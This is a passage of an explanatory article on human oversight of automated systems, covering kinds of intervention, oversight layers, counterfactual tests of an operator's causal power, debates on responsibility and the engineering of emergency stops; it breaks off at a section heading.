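# Causal power in human oversight: when an operator can change what an automated system does

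## Human oversight and the ways an operator can intervene

Human oversight is the supervision of an automated system by at least one person, usually someone with the authority to influence what the system does or the effects it has. Its main purpose is to reduce risk, and legislators have come to rely on it. The EU's AI Act, for example, requires it for the AI systems it classes as high-risk. What the person needs to be able to do varies a lot from system to system. Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024) give two very different examples in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*.

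A factory robot that helps a worker with assembly may need a stop button or a manual control, because it can injure someone within a fraction of a second. For an AI tool that assesses university applications and makes recommendations to the admission committee, it might be enough if somebody can disregard or replace the tool's output and then report possible problems to the company behind it. The European Data Protection Supervisor, the privacy regulator for the EU's own institutions, similarly asks for more formal, robust and fail-safe oversight where the risk to people's rights is high, and accepts lighter arrangements where it is low, in its checklist on human intervention (EDPS, 2026).

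Both cases involve the same parties. The oversight person, also called the operator, is the human whose job is to monitor the system and step in when it creates a risk. The provider is the organisation that builds the system, or commissions someone else to build it, and then sells it or otherwise brings it into use. The deployer is the organisation that uses the system under its own authority. Here, the providers are the robot's manufacturer and the software company, and the deployers are the factory and the university.

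The person overseeing a system usually decides very little about their own controls, so it matters who is responsible for them. At a 2025 research seminar, the legal scholar Anne Lauber-Rönsberg described how the AI Act divides this responsibility (Langer, Dachselt and colleagues, *Challenges of Human Oversight*). The provider carries the main responsibility. It must work out suitable oversight measures and either build them into the system or tell the deployer how to carry them out. The deployer must then choose people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and support them. This division fits some products badly. For example, a smart toy has a provider and a child who plays with it, but possibly no deployer, and Lauber-Rönsberg left open what should apply there.

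Sterz and colleagues hold that an oversight person is effective if and only if they meet four conditions. They need causal power, the ability to make a change that matters to the risk, which someone with a broken stop button lacks. They need epistemic access, meaning enough knowledge to recognise the risk and a way of reducing it. A doctor with little experience of a disease may lack this when a diagnostic system gets the disease wrong. They need self-control, the capacity to decide on an action and follow through with it, which people lose, for example, when watching a fleet of autonomous vehicles is so dull that anyone's mind would wander. Finally, they need fitting intentions, meaning they must want to reduce the risk, unlike a racist who oversees an admissions tool and deliberately overwrites the results of highly ranked people of colour.

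A person can meet some of these conditions without meeting the others. The racist in the last example has plenty of causal power, while an alert, knowledgeable and well-meaning person whose button doesn't work has none. The oversight person can also do less to supply causal power than to meet the other conditions. Training and expertise help a bit, since a skilled operator may manage manoeuvres that a novice can't, but most causal power comes from the options that the provider builds in and the deployer allows. Regulators have taken up the basic idea. EDPS (2025), which cites Sterz and colleagues, defines oversight as the active involvement of at least one person who monitors the system, evaluates its decisions and can intervene if necessary.

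### Kinds of intervention

"Intervene" covers actions with quite different reach. The table sorts the common ones by what they act on and how quickly they take effect.

| Kind | What it acts on | How fast | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stop | The running of the machine or system | At once, if the operator reacts in time | Someone hits the button just before a robot injures a worker |
| Takeover | A process that carries on under manual control | At once, but the person then has to keep controlling it | A driver steers through a construction site |
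| Override | One output, before it takes effect | As long as the case stays open | A radiologist rejects the finding of an AI tool |
| Reversal | A decision that has already taken effect | Afterwards, so some harm may already have happened | A university reopens an application it had turned down |
| Change of thresholds or settings | How the system handles the next steps or cases | From the next step or case onwards | A plant operator raises the level at which a pump sets off a warning |
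| Escalation | Another person, who has more power over the system | As fast as that person responds | An admissions officer reports a recurring fault to the provider |

Stopping the system is probably the most complete power an operator has over the factory robot, but it works less well where the process can't just cease. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026), a multidisciplinary framework, gives the example of air traffic control, where aircraft can't stop in mid-air while someone investigates a software fault. Controllers can override a recommendation, or switch off a particular AI function and return to manual procedures. Many organisations also keep a basic backup system that does just enough to let every aircraft land.

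A stop can also be automatic. *The Law of Stop* (2026), a legal article on interrupting AI agents, argues that the safest design is sometimes for the machine to halt itself and then call someone, or even to override the person, as certified flight-control systems already do. So a system can be fairly safe even if its operator has little power over it, and a good automatic stop doesn't show that the operator can reduce the risk.

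Whether an intervention is an override or a reversal depends on its timing. For example, a warehouse system might decide to reorder some goods, after which a second AI system chooses the supplier and schedules the transport. A clerk who changes the quantity before the order goes out overrides the decision. Once the goods are on their way, the same correction means sending them back, which is a reversal. Sterz and colleagues point out that if the option to overwrite an output exists only for a split second, the person may not manage to press the button.

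Unlike the other interventions, escalation does not directly change the system. An automated system can also escalate to a person. In a self-driving scenario from Langer and colleagues, a remote overseer is responsible for a fleet in a given area but doesn't watch it continuously, so the vehicles escalate critical situations to the overseer. The overseer can then choose a route, contact a task force or put a vehicle into a safe state (a condition in which it can stay without causing further harm). The vehicles make time-critical decisions themselves. The passengers have the most to lose but can only contact the overseer.

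### Continuous control and single decisions

The robot and the admissions tool differ in how they act over time, which is a more basic difference than how dangerous they are. Herrmann (2026), in *Intervenability as a Design Requirement for Autonomy and Oversight within Human-Centered AI*, separates AI that controls a process continuously and in real time, such as a car or an aircraft, from AI that decides case by case, such as a tool for handling insurance claims. With continuous control, the situation keeps changing while the operator thinks. Case-by-case AI produces a discrete result that somebody can look at, often (though not always) with a pause before the result has any effect.

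Some systems fall in between. Predictive maintenance software monitors a pump in real time, but the plant operator can handle each warning as a separate case.

For both kinds of system Herrmann ranks interventions on six levels. The ranking goes by mental effort, which for him depends mainly on how much planning the intervention takes:

1. The user interrupts the system or rejects its decision, and lets it resume later. A driver pauses automatic parking while a group of small children walks past, or a clerk holds back an order until a storm is over.
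2. The user takes over the detailed work for a while, or modifies the decision in the current case. The driver sees that the car is about to roll onto the unprotected soil around a tree, and parks it herself.
3. The user temporarily changes the data, thresholds or rules behind the system's behaviour. The driver leaves the car to park itself but has it change direction further away from the tree.
4. The user makes such a change in order to find out what happens, for example by having a route planner avoid a certain road to see if deliveries get faster.
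5. The change concerns a future period or a type of future case, such as less garden watering over the coming days.
6. The user influences several connected processes and has to think about side effects, as when someone delays all the energy-hungry appliances in a smart home until the sun is back.

Herrmann derived these levels from action regulation theory, a psychological account of how people set goals, plan and use feedback. He did not test them on users. The levels are not ordered by speed. Taking over a car sits low on the scale because driving draws on routine, but a driver in manual control assesses the situation and corrects the steering or speed every 100 to 500 milliseconds. A higher level does not mean more causal power either. Pausing the car for the children is about the easiest intervention on the list, but it matters more than any change to the watering schedule.

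In the parking example, the driver can also stand between the car and the tree, so that the sensors register an obstacle and the car turns sooner. She influences the system through its surroundings, without touching any setting. An inventory of buttons would omit this option, and it also wouldn't show which buttons have no effect.

Herrmann uses "intervention" more narrowly than most. He applies it only to temporary changes, during which the system stays active in the background and takes over again after a set time, after a certain event or when the user says so. This excludes emergency stops, which shut the process down, and reconfiguration, which changes the system permanently. Sterz and colleagues count both stop buttons and parameter adjustments as ways to intervene. Their usage is better for questions about causal power, because a permanent change can reduce a risk just as well as a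 temporary one.

The narrow definition still has a practical point. Some truck drivers switch off their brake assistant near motorway entrances because cars merging close in front of the truck trigger unwanted braking. Occasionally they forget to switch it on again, which raises the risk of a rear-end collision. Herrmann proposes a button that suspends the assistant for a preset time, after which it switches back on and signals the change. He also observes that people tend to avoid emergency stops and let the process run, because a stop can mean a costly interruption and a slow restart. An operator who can choose only between a full shutdown and doing nothing can intervene, but may well hesitate to do so. It is hard to judge how much better a full range of temporary controls would work because, by Herrmann's own account, nobody has yet built a complete interface of this kind. Only single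 features exist, such as the party mode on a heating system.

### Three layers of oversight

In most organisations no single person holds all these powers. Gaube and colleagues divide oversight into at least three layers. Real-time oversight is meant to correct or halt individual outputs before they do harm. Systemic oversight covers the system's behaviour across many cases and can lead to retraining, redesign or a change in how people use it. Compliance oversight enforces legal and contractual obligations.

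Their radiology example is a tool that analyses CT scans of the head, highlights suspect regions and gives a probability that the patient has a haemorrhage. It can also draft the report. A radiologist reviews the scan and signs the report.

That radiologist is the real-time layer. They can ignore the tool's output, override it or stop displaying it, and they can get a second opinion or alert the stroke team. All of this happens immediately and concerns the patient whose scan is on the screen. The systemic layer consists of senior radiologists, clinical safety teams and system designers, who review the figures weekly or monthly, or after an incident or an update. They may restrict the tool to certain uses, suspend it, or demand that someone retrain it. Regulators, accreditation bodies and compliance officers make up the compliance layer. They can impose sanctions or withdraw the tool's certification,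 and they act on periodic audits and reports of serious incidents. (The general definition in the framework has compliance oversight monitoring "in real-time", which doesn't match this example and would be a strange way to run an audit.)

Suppose the hospital buys a new scanner and the tool starts to miss small bleeds on its images. Gaube and colleagues list a change of scanner among the conditions under which such a tool may underperform. A radiologist who notices a missed bleed can remove the risk for that patient by writing the correct report, but the next patient's radiologist may trust the tool. The first radiologist has complete power over the signed report but can affect the model only through whatever action follows from a message to the systemic layer. The clinical lead can suspend the tool for the affected diagnoses and report the fault to the vendor. This protects every patient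 in the hospital but doesn't repair the tool, and the framework names dependency on vendors as one of the constraints on this layer. The clinical lead has no power over other hospitals with the same scanner, where the provider or a regulator would have to intervene.

The layers are roles, so one person can belong to several. The radiologist who uses the tool for a diagnosis is also its real-time overseer, and contributes to systemic oversight by reporting a pattern of errors. The person closest to the system does not always have the least power over it. In another worked case, people with type 1 diabetes wear a pump that adjusts their insulin automatically. They can override its suggestions or suspend the automation whenever they want, while clinicians adjust the underlying therapy settings and the manufacturer updates the firmware.

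Gaube and colleagues wrote these cases to try out a documentation template, so they show how an organisation could distribute the powers, and a real hospital may do it differently. The distribution can be awkward even in these cases. In their hiring example, an AI system scores recorded job interviews, and it does worse when the audio is poor and English isn't the applicant's first language. The hiring manager can check an individual recording and notice the problem, but the manager's only listed intervention is to ignore the score and assess that applicant independently. Stopping the scoring module is up to a technician, who watches benchmarks for whole groups of applicants, and the compliance officers, who assess problems that others report to them.

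## Conceptual analysis: when an operator has the power to make a difference

The hiring manager who can ignore a bad score but can't stop the module that produces it has some power over the system, but it isn't obvious whether that power is enough. Sterz and colleagues define an agent's causal power as "the power to establish a sufficient causal connection" to "the relevant aspect of the world".

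The definition requires a person to have a power, not to use it. Someone who works beside a reliable robot has causal power even if they never touch the stop button in their whole career. Someone who freezes as the robot arm swings towards a colleague also has causal power, but lacks self-control.

For an oversight person, the relevant aspect of the world is some part of the system or its effects, above all the risk. An operator who can dim the robot's status lights can affect the robot but not the chance that it hurts anybody. An operator who can pull the colleague out of the way has power over the risk without affecting the robot.

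"Sufficient" means that the connection has to be strong enough for the job. An operator who can slow the arm slightly has a causal connection to the injury, but may only be able to make the arm hit the colleague a moment later.

Few of the usual ways of improving oversight increase causal power. Sterz and colleagues list sixteen factors that typically help or hinder an oversight person, such as motivation, exhaustion and how understandable the system is. They count fourteen as affecting what the person knows, but only five as affecting causal power: the options for intervening, the adaptability of the system, training, expertise in the field and time pressure. They present the list as an overview of examples and say that parts of it still need empirical research. Even so, it gives reason to doubt that a better dashboard will make up for a control that has no effect.

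### Observers, pseudo-options and costly options

A mere observer doesn't meet the definition because nothing they can do affects the system or its effects. Suppose someone watches the robot on a video feed from another building. If she can phone somebody on the factory floor who will answer in time, she isn't a mere observer, because a warning can get the colleague out of the way. Without the phone, she can't prevent the accident, however much she knows about it.

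Someone with a pseudo-option is in the same position but appears not to be. Sterz and colleagues give the examples of a stop button that malfunctions and an environment that ignores the human's actions by default. The button has a technical fault that testing can reveal. The second case is harder to detect because every device may work. Suppose an admissions officer corrects a score and the software confirms that it saved the correction, but the committee then receives a list with the original scores. The officer can't tell from her screen that her correction had no effect.

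A pseudo-option can therefore be worse than no option, because an officer who knew she could not change the score might have phoned the committee. Gaube and colleagues warn of an illusion of human control, in which people are responsible for preventing harm but lack the means to do so.

An operator can also wrongly believe that she lacks power. *Moral Responsibility and the Principle of Alternative Possibilities* (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2020) describes two smokers who illustrate both mistakes. Fred feels that he can resist a cigarette, but he can't. His sister Fanny feels too weak to resist and smokes, although a little effort would have been enough to stop her. An operator who believes that a dead stop button works is like Fred. An operator who wrongly believes that nobody reads her corrections is like Fanny. She has causal power but lacks epistemic access, so she probably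 won't bother to correct anything.

Unattractive options are a different case because they are still real options. Sterz and colleagues mention someone who pushes a stop button for fun and halts an entire production line. That is a terrible idea, but the option is real because the button does stop the line. The option is just as real when there is a good reason to use it, such as saving someone's hand, even though halting the line may cost a lot of money.

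The case is harder if the operator would lose their job for pressing the stop button. The encyclopedia entry discusses Keyne, who hands his wallet to a mugger who threatens "your money or your life". Keyne controlled his arm, so in one sense he could have refused. In another sense no reasonable person could have, and the entry finds no clear answer. For oversight, it helps to separate the operator's causal power, which depends on whether the stop would work, from the operator's incentives, which bear on whether anyone can fairly expect them to press the button. A threat from the boss changes only the incentives. The worker's hand can be crushed because the button doesn't work or because the operator is afraid to press it, and rewiring the button fixes only the first problem.

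### The counterfactual test

We can check whether an operator has causal power by comparing what happens if they act with what happens if they don't, keeping the situation the same. If the harm is equally likely and equally bad either way, the operator has no power over it in that situation.

This test has a well-developed theory behind it. On manipulability accounts of causation, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation and Manipulability* surveys, causes are something like handles: if C causes E, then changing C in the right way is a way of changing E. The philosopher James Woodward's version relies on the idea of an intervention, which here is a technical term. It means a "surgical" change to one thing, such that anything else that changes does so only because of it. An intervention in this sense doesn't have to come from a human being. (A gust of wind could do it.)

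A barometer shows why the change has to be surgical. Low air pressure moves the needle and also brings storms, so the needle predicts storms well. But pushing the needle with a finger doesn't change the weather. Watching the needle therefore isn't enough to tell whether it causes storms, and we have to move it without changing the air pressure to find out.

The same trap exists with stop buttons. Suppose a sensor detects a person near the robot, sounds an alarm and also halts the arm automatically. Each time the alarm sounds, the operator slams the button, and each time the arm stops. The records show a perfect match between presses and stops, and the button may have been dead for years. Woodward's conditions for a proper intervention translate into fairly practical advice for testing it:

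- The tester alone should decide when to press, so that nothing else sets the button.
- The press should affect the arm only through the button. If the tester also shouts and a colleague pulls the plug, the test is worthless.
- The decision to press shouldn't come from anything that could stop the arm by another route, such as the alarm.
- The tester should leave the other causes of a stop as they were.

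Under these conditions, the effect of pressing the button is H(press, B) − H(don't press, B), where H is the expected harm and B stands for the circumstances. The difference is negative for a useful control, since pressing lowers the harm, and zero for a pseudo-option. It is positive for a control that makes things worse, for example because the arm stops while it is holding a worker's wrist.

Whether an operator has causal power depends heavily on the circumstances, B in the formula. An override that works on a weekday might not work after the committee has met, and a stop might not work during a blackout. So "she has causal power" is always short for "she has causal power in these circumstances", and a demonstration on a quiet afternoon may not be good evidence that she has it on the night shift.

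Woodward's account also treats omissions as causes, which suits oversight because most failures of oversight are things that somebody didn't do. If a gardener doesn't water a plant and it dies, the failure to water it caused the death, because watering would have changed the result. Theories that require a physical process to run from cause to effect don't count this omission as a cause, because nothing passes from the gardener to the plant. On the interventionist account, an operator's failure to press the button is among the causes of the injury if the button works, but not if it is dead, since pressing it would then have changed nothing.

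The test goes wrong if one applies it to a single event with a backup. If the automatic stop would have halted the arm anyway, the operator's press made no difference on that occasion, even though the button works. The comparison should therefore cover all the circumstances the oversight is meant for, including those in which the automatic stop fails.

### Gates and switches

Since the test compares acting with not acting, its result depends heavily on what the system does when nobody acts. *Constitutive vs. Corrective* (Baum and Laux, 2026) classifies human involvement on this basis. In the paper's usage, a "human in the loop" is a gate, because the process can't produce a decision without that person's contribution. A "human on the loop" is a switch, because the process produces decisions by default and the person can prevent, modify or override them.

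The same person can be a gate for one decision and a switch for another. Baum and Laux describe a self-driving vehicle that needs a human to confirm each lane change, so this person is a gate for lane changes. The vehicle also chooses its own route around traffic unless somebody overrides it, so the same person is a switch for routing. If the person dozes off, the vehicle stays in its lane but still follows the route it chose.

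An operator with a button that does nothing doesn't even count as a switch, because the definition requires at least one possible course of events in which the person's intervention changes the decision or the process. An operator whose control works once in a thousand attempts meets this requirement, but nobody would call that sufficient causal power. Baum and Laux accept that the right causal position is typically necessary for effective oversight but isn't enough.

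Switches also differ in when they work. Synchronous correction happens in real time, as when someone watches a dashboard and steps in immediately. Asynchronous correction comes later: a person goes through the daily logs or a weekly audit and then adjusts the settings or has the system retrained. Anticipatory correction comes first, when a person sets limits on what the system may do before it acts. Of the three, only synchronous correction can change the decision that the system is making right now. (A university that reopens an application it has already rejected doesn't fit comfortably anywhere here, because Baum and Laux's asynchronous correction is aimed at future behaviour. For the applicant, that kind of reversal may be the most important one.)

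Emergency braking is an example of anticipatory correction. The vehicle brakes too fast for a person to correct it in the moment. But a person who can adjust the sensitivity or the trigger distance before an emergency arises, perhaps within legal limits, still has some power over how it brakes.

Baum and Laux add three requirements to keep this category from including every engineer. The system must already be in operation, the limits must concern a particular setting where it operates, and the person must be able to observe its behavior and revise the limits. An engineer who sets a threshold once and never returns to it has made a design choice and doesn't count as an overseer.

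### Approving every case

Baum and Laux hold that a person who has to approve every decision may provide no oversight at all, even though such a gate looks like the strongest position to be in because the operator can stop anything by withholding approval.

Baum and Laux argue that an overseer must be systematically prepared and in a position to monitor the process consciously and intervene, so that the risks are substantially reduced. A clerk who approves four hundred recommendations a day without reading them meets none of these conditions. The clerk's click is just an input the process requires to run, like electricity. They describe such a person as effectively a component of the machine's operational logic.

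In this example the clerk has causal power and doesn't use it. In other cases the gate gives the clerk less power than it seems to. A refusal may send the case to a colleague, who approves it. The software may bring the case back every morning until the clerk gives in. Or the clerk may only be able to approve or refuse, when the right answer is to pay the claimant a different amount. And if the harm lies in delay, for example because the claimant needs the money for rent, withholding approval causes it. In each of these cases, applying the counterfactual test to the risk gives a clear result, whereas applying it only to the click would make the clerk seem very powerful.

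Baum and Laux go further and define oversight as corrective, so being a gate does not make someone an overseer. This seems too strict as a claim about power. A clerk who reads every file and whose refusals take effect reduces the risk, and would be effective under Sterz and colleagues' four conditions. Baum and Laux can accommodate this case because they allow one person to hold both roles, but they worry that someone who keeps a process running is involved in it and may lose the distance needed to judge it.

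When there is nobody else to give the job to, Baum and Laux suggest placing an independent overseer in the systemic or compliance layer, and designing the system to flag when the operator's judgement differs from an independent benchmark. The additional overseer adds a means of intervening that the clerk doesn't control. The benchmark adds no power, but it may prompt the clerk to use the power they already have.

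### Capability, feasibility and a worked illustration

Gaube and colleagues name two preconditions for a successful intervention. The first is oversight capability, which covers a person's authority, skill, willingness to act and correct understanding of the situation, as well as coordination where several people share the responsibility. The second is intervention feasibility, which depends on whether the action is available, applies to the case and addresses the risk. Feasibility also depends on how often people would have to intervene, how much effort and money it takes, how urgent the matter is and what damage the intervention might do.

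The list covers more than causal power. It includes willingness, which belongs with what Sterz and colleagues call fitting intentions, and understanding the situation, which belongs with epistemic access. Gaube and colleagues treat a very expensive stop as less feasible, whereas Sterz and colleagues still count it as a real option. An organisation planning its oversight should probably use the broader list, because a stop gives no protection if nobody dares to press it. For working out afterwards what went wrong, it is better to consider the cost of a stop separately from its effect.

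A made-up example shows how the parts combine. The numbers are an illustration and don't come from any study. Suppose a system produces 100 harmful outputs. The operator notices 80 of them. In half of those cases there is still time to act, which leaves 40. The operator acts in all 40, and 90% of the interventions take effect, so the operator averts 36 harms:

100 × 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.9 = 36

The table changes one thing at a time and then replaces the working control with a pseudo-option.

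| Situation | Noticed | Of these, in time | Of these, effective | Harms averted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 80% | 50% | 90% | 36 |
| Operator notices everything | 100% | 50% | 90% | 45 |
| Operator is always in time | 80% | 100% | 90% | 72 |
| Every timely intervention works | 80% | 50% | 100% | 40 |
| Pseudo-option | 80% | 50% | 0% | 0 |
| Pseudo-option, operator notices everything | 100% | 50% | 0% | 0 |

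Because the shares are multiplied together, the smallest one limits the result most. In this example, the smallest share is time, so giving the operator longer to react would help far more than perfect vigilance. With a pseudo-option, the last share is zero, so training, explanation and monitoring cannot avert any harm through that control.

The second factor is also partly a matter of causal power. If the operator is late because they took a while to understand a warning, the problem is epistemic access. But if the override is available only for a split second, the operator lacks causal power, however well they understand what is going on.

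The illustration simplifies real cases by treating all harms as equally bad, when the ones that operators miss could well be the worst. It also assumes that the operator never interferes with a harmless output. If the operator stopped some harmless outputs and six of those stops caused harm, the net benefit would fall from 36 to 30. Gaube and colleagues allow for this kind of harm when they say that the most demanding kind of oversight reduces the risks from human intervention as well as those from the AI.

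### How much power a context needs

Whether 36 out of 100 is good or terrible depends on what the harms are and what else could prevent them. The next table compares four cases. The insulin pump and air traffic control are worked cases from Gaube and colleagues. The robot and the admissions tool are examples from Sterz and colleagues, with some plausible details added.

| | Factory robot | Admissions tool | Insulin pump | Air traffic control |
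|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time to harm | Down to milliseconds | Usually days or weeks | Often minutes to hours | Often minutes, sometimes less |
| Can someone undo it? | Not an injury | Often, while places remain | Partly | A delay perhaps, a collision never |
| Severity | Serious injury | An unfair rejection | Seizures, loss of consciousness | Many deaths |
| Number of cases | One machine, running constantly | Perhaps thousands of applicants | One patient, day and night | Many aircraft at once |
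| Is stopping safe? | Usually, though costly | Yes, the committee can read the files | The automation yes, the insulin not for long | Not the aircraft, but single AI functions yes |
| Who else can act? | People nearby | Committee, provider | Carers, clinicians, manufacturer | Pilots, supervisors, other controllers |

Nobody can deliberate in the moment before the robot injures someone. Sterz and colleagues accept reflexively pressing the button as a real decision, but when there is too little time even for a reflex, only limits set in advance or an automatic stop will help.

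With the admissions tool, there is time to correct mistakes, so a fairly weak and slow control can be enough to protect an individual applicant. It isn't enough if the tool is slightly unfair to thousands of people, because an operator can't overwrite scores one by one fast enough, and most of the affected files may look unremarkable. Someone then has to change or withdraw the tool, which the person reading the files usually has no power to do. An override also becomes much less useful once the university has filled its places.

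An insulin pump adjusts the background supply of insulin by itself but relies on the user to start the doses for meals, so the user is a switch for the background supply and a gate for the meal doses. In principle, the user's power over the automation is nearly complete. While they are asleep, however, it depends on an alarm waking them, and Gaube and colleagues list sensor errors, lost signals and flat batteries among the ways in which warnings can fail. Dangerously low blood sugar can also make the user lose consciousness, leaving them unable to intervene when it is most necessary. That is a strong reason to have a parent, a partner or a school nurse who can also act.

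A fault in the pump can also turn a real option into a pseudo-option, with no change to the software. Gaube and colleagues mention that users may fail to detect blockages. If the tube is blocked, the user can order a manual dose and see it on the screen, but no insulin reaches the body. The user still has power over the risk if they have another way to take insulin and know that they need it.

Air traffic controllers can't stop everything, so they need several good alternatives. They can reject a recommendation, modify it, or check with a pilot or a supervisor. Their supervisors can split a busy sector or merge quiet ones, which changes how many aircraft each controller handles and therefore what that controller can manage in time. Gaube and colleagues point out that an automated solution to one conflict may create another, and a controller's own solution could presumably do the same. An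 intervention may therefore change what happens without reducing the risk.

When other people can act, no single operator needs all the power. But this only works if the others would actually act. Two people who each expect the other to act are less useful than one person who knows that he or she is responsible, and Gaube and colleagues warn that unclear responsibilities between controllers and supervisors could make oversight fail.

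More power isn't always better, either. An operator who can overwrite any admissions score can also overwrite the fair ones. A driver with no limits on the braking settings could make the brakes useless. This is why Baum and Laux's example allows for a legal range, and it is one reason the definition requires sufficient power rather than as much as possible.

### Is "sufficient" too vague?

Somebody deciding whether to install a particular control may find this frustrating. The definition uses the word "sufficient" without giving a threshold, so two people can agree on every fact about a button and still disagree about whether its operator has causal power.

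Sterz and colleagues reply that the vagueness is intentional, because contexts need different amounts of causal power and a fixed figure would be wrong in most of them. They also regard effectiveness as a matter of degree. By their account, an oversight person is effective if they are effective enough for the context. They call how much is enough "an open and important question" and don't try to answer it. Baum and Laux face the same difficulty with their requirement that an overseer "substantially" reduce risk, and they note that there is no clear ground truth for what is safe enough.

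Philosophers haven't found a sharp boundary for abilities in general either. The ability to resist a threat or a craving fades gradually, and the Stanford entry on alternative possibilities concludes that any line would be arbitrary. So it would be a bit unfair to expect a sharp boundary from a theory of oversight.

This seems right as a defence of the definition, but it doesn't much help the person making the purchasing decision, who has to set a threshold anyway. They can set one for their own case by naming the harm, the time available and the share of attempts that must succeed. For example, they might require a robot's stop to work practically every time but accept an admissions override that occasionally needs a second attempt. Such a threshold will be partly a value judgement. Averting none of 100 harms is clearly insufficient wherever the threshold is set, even if people disagree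 about whether averting 36 is enough.

### Does responsibility require the power to change the outcome?

Another objection, from the philosophy of free will, concerns a claim that Sterz and colleagues make about blame. They define moral responsibility by causal power, epistemic access and self-control, and they consider an oversight person effective if and only if that person is morally responsible and has fitting intentions. If they are right, someone who lacks causal power over a risk isn't responsible for reducing it.

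Most people find this natural because it fits the traditional principle that a person is responsible for what they did only if they could have done otherwise. In 1969 the philosopher Harry Frankfurt attacked this principle with a series of thought experiments, and Fischer (2010), in *Precis of My Way*, gives a version of the problem that closely resembles oversight.

A driver wants to turn right, turns the wheel and goes right. He does not know that the steering is broken and that the car would have gone right even if he had tried to go left. Fischer says that the driver has guidance control, because he guides the car to the right for his own reasons, but lacks regulative control, the power to guide it somewhere else. John Locke's example is a man who happily stays in a room without knowing that the door is locked. Both men could still have tried to do something else, so Frankfurt added a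 hidden intervener who would step in at the first sign of a different choice. Fischer concludes that responsibility requires guidance control, and that it therefore depends on whether the action came from the person's own way of reasoning and whether that way of reasoning responds to reasons.

The left turn in this story is a pseudo-option. Now suppose an admissions officer sees an unfair rejection, likes it because she is prejudiced, and confirms it. Unknown to her, the software discards all corrections, so the applicant would have been rejected whatever she did. On Fischer's view, she can be responsible for confirming the rejection even though she had no power to prevent it.

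Fitting intentions don't restore the connection between responsibility and effectiveness. Suppose a fair-minded officer has the same useless correction button and confirms a good recommendation. She acts for her own good reasons, and Fischer would readily credit her for it. But she offers no protection against the next bad recommendation. If guidance control is enough for responsibility, then a person can be responsible and well-meaning without being effective.

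Sterz and colleagues can answer that they always define responsibility with respect to some aspect of the world. On this account, the fair-minded officer is responsible for her confirmation but not for reducing the risk, because she has no causal power over the risk. This preserves the equation but makes it true by definition, since the same three conditions appear on both sides. Someone who agrees with Fischer would probably start from a different account of responsibility. Sterz and colleagues also explain self-control as guidance control in Fischer and Mark Ravizza's sense, while requiring that the agent can decide for *any* path of action. This is odd, because the requirement sounds a lot like the freedom to choose otherwise, which guidance control doesn't include.

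None of this weakens the case for causal power as a condition of reducing risk. Responsibility may depend on how an action actually came about. Risk reduction depends on a comparison between what happens with the operator's action and what would happen without it, so an operator who can't bring about a different outcome can't reduce the risk, however freely they act. Fischer himself distinguishes robust alternatives from mere "flickers of freedom", such as the bare possibility of trying. Pressing a dead button is a flicker of this kind. (If the press leaves an entry in a log that a technician reads in time, it is more than that, and the button isn't entirely dead.)

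The disagreement about blame may also be smaller in practice than it looks, because oversight usually fails through omission. The Stanford entry describes an indifferent lifeguard who lets a swimmer drown and is responsible for the death. If, unknown to him, a current would have kept him from reaching the swimmer, many people would still blame him for not trying but hesitate to blame him for the death. Similarly, an operator who ignores an alarm when the stop button doesn't work is at fault for ignoring the alarm, but pressing the button wouldn't have prevented the injury.

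The blame for the injury may then belong to whoever could have repaired the button. Sterz and colleagues' account allows several people to share responsibility, and a deployer who knew about the fault and had the means to fix it meets all three of their conditions. Gaube and colleagues note, however, that responsibility for a failure sometimes shifts from the designers or the organisation to the individual overseer, who becomes the scapegoat.

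## Engineering analysis: when a stop or a takeover works

A stop button can be in perfect working order and still come too late. The operator needs time to press it and the machine needs time to halt, so the operator's causal power depends on everything that happens between the first sign of danger and the halted machine. For the factory robot, the sequence looks like this:

1. Detection: a person or a sensor notices that a worker is too close to the arm.
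2. Decision: the operator concludes that the arm has to stop. A sensor skips this step because the designer made the decision in advance.
3. Actuation: the operator's hand reaches the button and pushes it.
4. Transmission: the signal travels through the control system to the motors and brakes.
5. Stopping: the arm slows down and comes to rest.
6. Safe state: the arm stays put without dropping its load, trapping anybody or starting again.

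The first five steps must all fit within the intervention window, which runs from the first sign of a problem to the moment when nobody can prevent the harm any more. It doesn't matter much where the time is saved. Brakes that stop the arm half a second sooner help as much as an operator who reacts half a second faster, and faster brakes are much easier to get than faster reactions.

A stop signal can also get lost, particularly over a wireless link, and pressing the stop button then does nothing. One remedy is to build the machine to halt whenever a regular "all is well" signal goes missing. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2023), known as the Machinery Regulation, requires this of remote-controlled mobile machinery.

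Stopping times change as brakes wear out. OSHA's *Machine Guarding eTool*, an online guide from the US workplace safety regulator, describes a device that measures how long a machine takes to stop after a signal. Employers can repeat the measurement later to check that a safeguard is still far enough from the danger.

### What an emergency stop has to do

The main international standard on emergency stops is ISO 13850, *Safety of machinery* (2015), from the International Organization for Standardization. It requires that a single human action be enough to trigger the stop. The stop must always be available and must override every other function in every operating mode, except that it must not impair other protective functions, such as releasing a trapped person or putting out a fire.

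Once someone presses the button, the stop must stay in force until a person deliberately resets it, and until then no start command may affect what it stopped. Engineers call this a latched state. The reset must only make a restart possible, not start the machine. According to *Safety of machinery*, iTeh Standards' summary of the standard, the instructions must also tell people to inspect the machine before they reset it.

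An accident described in OSHA's technical manual on robots shows why a restart should need a deliberate decision. A service worker cleaned the reflector of a light sensor while the robot was in automatic mode. The clean sensor then sent the signal to resume, and the robot continued its programme and hit the worker. A stop without a latch is similarly dangerous because it may protect people only while somebody holds the button down.

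The designer must also make the stop safe enough that the decision to press it "does not require the consideration of the resultant effects". This removes one reason for operators to hesitate, the fear that the stop itself will hurt somebody, but they may still hesitate because of the cost of an interruption, as Herrmann observed.

ISO 13850 doesn't apply to machines on which an emergency stop would not reduce the risk. The European Union's regulation has a similar exception for machines on which the device wouldn't reduce the risk, either because it wouldn't shorten the stopping time or because it wouldn't allow the special measures that the risk calls for. This is more or less the counterfactual test from the philosophy of causation, and it means that manufacturers don't have to fit buttons that would make no difference.

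The regulation also requires that, where machines work together, a stop control can halt all related equipment that would be dangerous if it kept running. If a conveyor feeds the robot, for example, stopping only the robot may leave a worker in the path of the next car door.

Even a stop that meets all these requirements is supposed to be a backup. Under both ISO 13850 and the EU regulation, it is a complementary measure that must not replace other safeguards. According to the sensor manufacturer Leuze, an emergency stop ranks below technical protective measures and design changes because a person has to trigger it.

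### Three categories of stop

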